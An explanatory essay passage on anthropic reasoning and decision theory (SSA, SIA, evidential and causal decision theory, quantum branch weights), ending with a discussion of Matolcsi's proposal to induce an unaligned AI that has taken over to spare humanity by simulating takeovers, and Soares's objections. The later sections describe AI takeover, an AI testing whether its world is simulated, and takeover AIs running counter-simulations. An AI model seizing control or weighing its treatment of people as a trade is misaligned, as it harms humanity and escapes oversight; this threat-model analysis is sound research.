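This argument fails if nothing can delay AI any longer, or if alignment is so hard that no human population would solve it in 50 years. Different people on different branches may all make the same mistake. Small changes often have no lasting effect on large outcomes. Once the industrial revolution was under way, for example, only a strange run of accidents would have stopped it. Chaotic events will make the branches differ, but not necessarily in whether civilisation keeps control.

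When Matolcsi pressed him about the present day, Soares agreed that the share is well above 2^-75 in some worlds he considers plausible. For worlds in which Earth is utterly doomed, he still guessed that it would take more than 75 coincidences to save us, but said he hadn't thought about it in detail. Later, while the two were drafting the terms of a bet, Soares conceded that one of his arguments about paying AIs was wrong, but this concession didn't concern the size of the share.

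### Where should the count begin?

Soares and Matolcsi disagreed partly because they counted branches from different starting points. The people Soares described as beyond saving were those who can already hear the AI's factories approaching. Matolcsi was thinking of branches that split from ours today, and he also asked why the count shouldn't begin 200 years ago.

Moving the start earlier brings in more branches that succeed, but fewer of the people on them count as us:

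| When the branches separated | Could luck change the outcome? | Who is on them |
|---|---|---|
| In the last moments before a takeover | Almost never | The same people |
| A few years before | Disputed | Almost the same people, with different recent memories |
| 50 years before | Very probably, according to Soares | People over 50, who have led different lives since |
| 200 years before | Yes, if human civilisations can succeed at all | Nobody now alive |

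People disagree about how quickly the inhabitants of another branch stop being "us". Matolcsi pointed out that in two years, most branches will contain someone with his memories and identity card, and he would call all of them himself. Greenblatt noted that many people alive today were already alive 35 years ago, so they have counterparts on branches that separated then, and may care about those counterparts and their children. Soares thought that people are much stricter about who counts as "us". He had watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat, lose, and mourn that a different person would get to eat it.

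Counting branches from an earlier date doesn't always raise the share that keep control of AI. Suppose that in 1990, 10% of the weight ahead led to a civilisation that keeps control. Since then, a tenth of the total weight has gone to careful histories, where the share is now 91%, and nine tenths to careless ones, where it is 1%. The average is still 0.1 × 91% + 0.9 × 1% = 10%, because branching only divides the weight that was already there. Moving the start back to 1990 therefore raises the share from 1% to 10% if we live in a careless history, but lowers it from 91% to 10% if we live in a careful one. Starting earlier raises the share only for people whose own history has gone badly since then, which is the case Soares was discussing.

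The starting point determines the evidence H in the ratio w(H and F) / w(H). If H is only that a civilisation descended from the humans of 1990 is close to building advanced AI, the share is 10%. If H also includes everything that has happened since 1990, the share is 91% or 1%, depending on what happened. A forecast for our own civilisation should use the fuller evidence, so the count should begin now. Counting from an earlier date measures how often civilisations with our past up to that date keep control of advanced AI.

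### Letting a quantum coin decide

If the outcome depends on a choice that people would make the same way on practically every branch, they could let a quantum measurement decide instead, so that the choice differs between branches. Suppose a government is considering a large investment in AI research and has no idea whether it would help. It gives credence 1/2 to the hypothesis that investing causes a catastrophe on branches with 98% of the weight while holding back is perfectly safe, and 1/2 to the reverse.

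If it invests on every branch, either 2% or 100% of the weight survives. If it tosses a quantum coin and invests only on heads, half the weight takes the safe option whichever hypothesis is true. The surviving share is then certain to be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 2% = 51%.

| | Same choice on every branch | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share that survives | 51% | 51% |
| Chance that at least 40% survives | 50% | 100% |
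| Chance that at least 60% survives | 50% | 0% |
| Chance that at least 40% suffers a catastrophe | 50% | 100% |

Before the toss, every person in the country has a 51% chance of surviving, whether or not the government uses the coin. The coin changes only the government's uncertainty about the share of branches that survive, because it replaces a gamble on the whole future with a known mixture of good and bad branches. Someone who wants to be sure that a substantial part of the future survives might welcome that. Someone who most wants to avoid a world where catastrophe is common would rather not toss the coin, and someone who cares only about the expected share has no reason to toss it. The coin also does little for someone who wants at least one branch to survive, since with so many branches that is almost certain anyway.

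The choice also has to affect the dangers people face. Choosing house colours by quantum coin would create branches with differently painted houses but the same dangers. And if history has only one track, a quantum coin works like any other coin, with the same 51% chance of survival and no other branches to spread the risk across.

Tossing the coin lowers the expected surviving share whenever one option looks better than the other. If the government is 60% confident that holding back is the safe choice, holding back everywhere gives an expected surviving share of 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 2%, or 60.8%. The quantum coin still gives 51%, so the government would give up almost ten percentage points to be certain of the share.

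## How should these weights affect decisions?

Whether to toss the quantum coin depended partly on what the government cared about. Many bets that seem to require a choice between SSA and SIA also depend partly on what the bettor cares about. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) shows how to decide on such bets without making that choice.

In his approach, a person assumes that everyone in exactly her position will choose as she does, because they all reason alike. She picks the policy that would turn out best if all of them followed it. To compare policies, she uses the probabilities an outsider would give each world, without updating on her own existence.

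Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Everyone it creates can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of x pounds, the buyers lose x in total after heads and gain 2 − 2x in total after tails. Someone who cares about the total expects

**½ × (2 − 2x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2**

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. A believer in SIA would pay the same price, but this buyer never used a credence of 2/3 in tails. Buyers who care about other things will pay other prices:

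| What the buyer cares about | Gain after heads | Gain after tails | Highest price | Acts as if she held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total gain | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 | SIA |
| Everyone's average gain | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 | SSA |
| Only her own body | −x or 0, with equal chances | 1 − x | £2/3 | SIA |
| Only herself, but if one person exists, that person counts as her | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 | SSA |

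If the coin lands heads, a buyer who cares only about her own body has a 50% chance of not existing, which halves her expected loss. Selfish people can therefore act as if they believed either rule, depending on what they count as themselves.

The same calculation works for worlds A and B. Suppose every civilisation at our stage can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if that civilisation keeps control. Civilisations buy 10 coupons in A and 900 in B, and nine pay out in each world. Someone who cares about total profit expects ½(9 − 10x) + ½(9 − 900x), and will pay up to 2.0p per coupon. Someone who cares about average profit expects ½(0.9 − x) + ½(0.01 − x), and will pay up to 45.5p. SIA and SSA with the narrow class, respectively, gave these same figures for our chance of keeping control. Here the two buyers agree about every fact and differ only in whether a policy matters more where more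 civilisations follow it.

Armstrong defends the method with principles about consistency. One is that a person can commit herself to a later choice if her later self remembers the commitment and wants the same things. Another is that how a situation came about doesn't matter if the people, choices, results and probabilities are the same, so the newly created buyers should bet as if an earlier person had planned for them. For selfish buyers, he also needs the principle that two situations call for the same decision if they allow the same combinations of choices and those combinations lead to the same gains. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what her choice brings about, can object to this last principle because no buyer's purchase causes another's.

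The presumptuous philosopher's bet on the larger universe, which may contain a trillion trillion copies of him, depends on whether he is selfish or altruistic. If he is selfish, he bets only at even odds, because he doesn't care what the copies win. If he is altruistic, he accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because all the copies win together. Armstrong considers this no stranger than any other case of multiplying small probabilities by large stakes. The comparison is fair, but people who distrust such multiplication will still find the altruist's bet reckless.

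The doomsday argument also becomes a matter of what people value. Suppose X and Y are unrelated events, each with a 50% chance of happening, and X would let humanity reach 100 trillion people instead of 100 billion. Someone who cares about the average gain per person values a coupon that pays £1 if Y happens about 500 times as much as one that pays £1 if X happens, because a pound raises the average more in a small population. She therefore bets as if she expected doom, although she thinks X and Y are equally likely.

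The reference class problem returns when the buyer in the machine example has to decide whom to include in the average. If she also cares about one bystander, the most she will pay rises from 50p to 57p. With ten bystanders it is 65p, and with a huge population it approaches 67p. The method also doesn't help an astronomer who wants to know whether life is common and has no bet to place. Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool for these problems, but that seems too quick, since people want to know many things they will never bet on.

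### Counting the same copies twice

Under evidential decision theory, a person counts everything that her choice is evidence for, including things she doesn't cause. If two copies reason alike, buying a coupon is strong evidence that the other copy buys one too. For someone who cares about the total, the highest price in the machine example now depends on both her credence and her decision theory:

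| | Credence in tails 1/2 | Credence in tails 2/3, as under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | 50p | 67p |
| Evidential decision theory | 67p | 80p |

The policy with the highest expected total is to pay at most 67p. A buyer who combines SIA with evidential decision theory expects ⅔(2 − 2x) − ⅓x, so she is willing to pay 75p, but a policy of buying at that price loses 12.5p on average. She counts the second copy twice, once when she raises her credence in tails and again when she doubles the gain from tails. In worlds A and B, the same mistake turns the factor of 90 into 8,100 and cuts the price of the coupon on keeping control from 2.0p to 1.0p.

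*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) proves that if the payoff from each waking doesn't depend on her choices at the others, a causal decision theorist who reasons like a thirder always maximises her expected payout, while a halfer sometimes fails to. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) likewise pairs causal decision theory with thirding, and evidential decision theory with "double halving", a version of the 1/2 answer that stays at 1/2 even if Beauty learns that it is Monday.

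But a winning combination doesn't prove that the beliefs in it are correct. In another of Conitzer's examples, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 for never pressing Right, $300 for pressing it once, nothing for twice and $100 for three times. If she assumes that her other two selves both press the same button, pressing Right earns her $100 more than pressing Left, whichever button they press. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right every time and gets $100 instead of the $200 she would get for always pressing Left. Conitzer then adds a coin that leaves the game unchanged 99% of the time and otherwise pays $100 for every Left. A causal decision theorist who mistakenly swaps these two probabilities will press Left and earn more on average than one who has them right.

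Double counting can also occur when the number of observers is fixed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a calculator that is right 99% of the time and reports that some mathematical claim is true. He had given the claim a 50% chance, so he should now be 99% confident. Suppose many copies of him in a vast universe are offered the same bet on the claim, and he cares about their total winnings. If the claim is true, 99% of the copies see this result, and if it is false, 1% do. If he multiplies his 99-to-1 odds by this ratio, he counts the calculator's report twice and gets odds of 9,801 to 1, so he would risk $1,000 to win $1. Given the original 50% chance that the claim is true, that policy loses an average of about $4.50 per copy.

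The philosopher Rachael Briggs constructed a pair of bets that exploits the error. With the small margin in the bets set at $1, Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins $17 if the coin lands heads and loses $14 if it lands tails. At each waking she can take another that loses $19 after heads and wins $6 after tails. If she follows evidential theory with SIA, she accepts every bet and loses $2 either way ($17 − $19 after heads, and −$14 + $6 + $6 after tails).

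DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, replies that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will refuse the combination. If she can't, then on waking she has good reason to think tails is more likely, and the Sunday bet is already in the past. He adds that her credence in tails shouldn't depend on which decision theory she accepts or on whether she is selfish. Giving up SIA doesn't always protect an evidential decision theorist. By his account, *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) describes a case where people make the same choice despite having different evidence, and where an evidential decision theorist who only rules out worlds containing nobody with her evidence faces a sure loss.

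A person's belief about a coin shouldn't depend on how generous she is, which is a reason to keep a forecast separate from a policy calculation. Someone choosing for all her copies can start from the probabilities an outsider would assign and count each copy once, whatever probability she gives tails when she wakes.

### Are branch weights a matter of caring?

Giving a branch ten times the weight has the same effect on decisions as treating everything on it as ten times as important. Some people therefore take the weights to express how much they care about each branch. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this a "caring measure", and Wei Dai has suggested that probabilities in general might work this way.

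Suppose a policy adds 10 units of welfare to a branch of weight 0.9 and takes 50 units from a branch of weight 0.1. Someone who cares about branches in proportion to their Born weight calculates a net gain of 4, while someone who cares about both equally, giving each a weight of 0.5, calculates a net loss of 20. On the caring view, neither is mistaken about the facts. The caring view avoids Adlam and Barandes's objection that no process selects one branch as ours, because a person can care about several real branches without being uncertain which is hers.

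If the weights reflect how much someone cares about each branch, forecasting seems to become a matter of taste. A forecaster who cared little about rainy branches could announce a 10% chance of rain when the Born weight was 90%, and nobody could call her wrong. But physicists have measured these weights, and their results didn't depend on what they cared about. Defenders of this view can appeal to Deutsch and Wallace's argument that rational people must follow the Born weights, but that argument needs additional premises.

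The caring view is more plausible where no observation could correct a forecast, such as when weighing two infinite universes against each other or choosing a programming language for UDASSA. But when people forecast rain or radioactive decay and ignore the Born weights, their forecasts will fail in branches that carry nearly all the weight. This argument isn't quite neutral, because it uses the disputed weights to count the failures, but anyone who rejects it also has to give up ordinary evidence for quantum mechanics.

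### Cooperation without contact

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who faces an exact copy of herself can expect the copy to match her choice, which is a reason to cooperate if she accepts evidential decision theory. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies it to civilisations that will never meet. If a very large universe contains others who think about such problems the way we do, then our taking their values into account is evidence that they take ours into account.

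This is where it matters most how common similar civilisations are. As a simple illustration, suppose each civilisation can move one unit of its resources from its favourite project to one that others value too. If we do this, our expected gain is

**(number of others) × (their resources relative to ours) × (value to us of each unit they move) × (rise in the chance that each one cooperates) − (our cost)**

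The numbers below are invented and assume that moving the unit costs us 0.4 units by our own values.

| Other civilisations | Resources of each, relative to ours | Value to us of each unit | Rise in chance | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% | +0.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% | −0.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | +0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | −0.4 |

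The last row always applies to a causal decision theorist, since our choice has no effect on distant civilisations. The calculation already multiplies the gain by the number of potential partners, which is 90 times as large in World B as in World A, so also using SIA to favour B would count the partners twice.

The civilisations' values matter as much as their number. Nearly all the civilisations in B lose control. If AI replaced them, AIs own most of the resources there, and cooperation is worth little unless it includes AIs. Lukas Finnveden examined this possibility in essays from 2023, where he asked whether we could benefit the values of distant AIs and whether our choices resemble theirs closely enough to be evidence about what they choose. An AI that has already taken over may know so much more than we do that our choice is almost no evidence about its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk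 lists these essays in its *Overview* of this research and says the subject isn't currently one of its research priorities.

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) considers norms instead of individual trades. The "cosmic host" is whatever powerful beings, such as advanced civilisations, simulators or gods, dominate the universe at the largest scale. Bostrom argues that if these beings have settled on norms, we may have moral and prudential reasons to build AI that respects those norms, and that insisting that human values always prevail could be unwise. Prevalence therefore matters here too, because a civilisation has more reason for humility if it has many powerful neighbours than if it is alone.

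Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about what other superrational civilisations want. His practical advice is to promote ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and to make sure that our wiser descendants take up superrational cooperation. This cautious approach seems right, because nobody can measure how strongly our choices are evidence about those of distant civilisations, and the gain from superrational cooperation is proportional to the strength of that evidence.

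### Paying AIs to spare people

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes a concrete trade of this kind. A civilisation that keeps control would simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI and wait for an AI to take over in each. If the simulated AI prevents rival AIs from arising, avoids harming people, and rewrites itself to leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. It must meet these conditions before it becomes clever enough to test whether its world is real. If it fails, the simulators would stop it, and the best it could expect is a computer to run on.

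A real AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Sparing people costs it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated. If q is its credence that it is simulated and it wants as many planets as possible, sparing people pays when

**10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11**

so a credence of just over 9% is enough.

The civilisations that keep control have to provide the resources for this. Let s be the share of histories, by weight, in which they succeed. If each successful civilisation runs n simulations and each failed history contains one real AI, simulated AIs have a total weight of sn and real ones have 1 − s. An AI then does better by sparing people if 10sn > 1 − s, so each successful civilisation must be ready to give away more than (1 − s)/s planets.

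Sparing people might also slow the AI down. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, and allows for a loss of up to one part in 100 million if aliens are competing for the same space. The last column uses this higher figure and assumes that every history has similar resources.

| Share of histories that keep control | Minimum payment if sparing people costs one planet | Minimum payment if it costs a year's delay |
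|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 1 part in 100 million of everything |
| 1% | 99 planets | 1 part in a million |
| 1 in a million | About a million planets | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | About 100 million planets | Everything |

An AI that maximises expected planets would respond the same way to a million simulations that each give it ten planets as to one that gives it ten million. Matolcsi prefers the million simulations, because an AI that reasons less abstractly may take the offer seriously only if it is probably in a simulation. Humans would lose planets overall in the trade. He still wants it because he cares about saving his friends and their children, and he accepts that a total utilitarian would think it a bad deal.

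### Soares's objections

Soares doubts that humans will control enough of the future to keep such a promise, which was the point of his 75 coincidences. Matolcsi answers that any civilisation similar enough to make the same promise could help keep it, including ones whose history split from ours 200 years ago. These civilisations could also simulate less competent ones, so that an AI in a badly run world would suspect that its simulators came from a better one.

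Including more civilisations in the trade helps only if the successful ones are willing to give up resources for the hopeless ones. Soares compares this to asking people to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt replies that a person could join the pool at the age of ten, before anyone knows who will smoke. The trade therefore works only if successful civilisations honour a bargain they would have accepted before learning how competent they were. Some decision theories recommend this, but nobody knows how many successful civilisations would follow such a theory.

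Soares also points out that the AIs that take over will have different goals. One may make paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would struggle to work out what each one wants. Matolcsi replies that simulating takeovers would produce AIs with roughly the same mixture of goals as the real ones. If a hundred goals are equally common, AIs with each goal get a hundredth of the planets given away but also account for a hundredth of the takeovers, so every AI faces the same odds as before. This seems to answer the objection if the simulations are accurate, though Matolcsi has some worry that his argument is wrong. His reply doesn't help with an AI whose goals are so cruel that nobody should give it planets.

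The survivors might prefer to use their resources for something else. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, so dividing resources between branches would waste some of their value. Matolcsi answers that many people would gladly give up a few planets to save Earth in another branch, and that the planets could come from those people's own shares. Commenters doubted that people can bind their future selves to the promise once they are safe, and one compared it to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi thinks an adult would usually keep such a vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. If an AI thinks the promise has a 50% chance of being kept, doubling the promised reward restores its expected value.

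A commenter raised the harder problem that an AI that takes over can run simulations too. It could create vast numbers of young AIs in worlds where sparing people brings no reward, so that a young AI would rarely expect to be in a simulation run by humans. The commenter concluded that only each side's chance of winning and what it offers should matter, not the number of simulations. This conclusion leaves the minimum payments in the table unchanged, but it removes the extra persuasion that Matolcsi hoped to get from running many simulations.

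Matolcsi himself doesn't consider the plan a reliable defence. An AI might dismiss the simulation hypothesis, suspect that its simulators have different aims, or kill many people during the takeover because speed matters more to it than the reward. The simulations could also contain people who suffer, which is a moral problem. He would prefer to fill them with actors or unconscious imitations. Otherwise, he would want to give the inhabitants an afterlife that leaves them glad to have existed.

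### Does this change what to do now?

One commenter on the proposal called such trades a possible multiplier on our success that leaves the order of outcomes unchanged. Suppose keeping control is worth 100 units and losing it is worth nothing. A project that raises the chance of keeping control by two percentage points is then worth 2 units, and one that raises it by one point is worth 1. If trade makes losing control worth 40, the projects are worth 1.2 and 0.6, so both are worth less but their ranking is the same.

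This holds for projects that differ only in how much they raise that chance. But a health project worth 1.5 units would rank below the better AI project before the trade and above it afterwards. The ranking can also change if projects help in different worlds. Suppose one project raises the share of civilisations that keep control by ten percentage points in world A, another raises it by one point in world B, and civilisations at our stage all choose alike. The first project saves 0.5 civilisations on average and the second saves 4.5, so someone who cares about the total number saved should choose the second. Someone who cares about the average share should choose the first, which raises it by 5 points instead of 0.5.

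Few real projects divide so neatly between crowded and sparse worlds, and nobody knows the numbers well enough to rely on such a reversal. The multiplier view is therefore a reasonable guide for most people deciding how to reduce the danger from AI. Matolcsi agrees that working out these trades is probably not a top priority. He published mainly to leave evidence, which an AI might one day read, that some humans would want to keep their side of such a trade. When a commenter urged him to commit only to thinking the matter over after humanity is safe, he suggested, as a compromise, going through with the scheme if it has no serious new drawbacks and the trade-off still looks much as it did in 2024.
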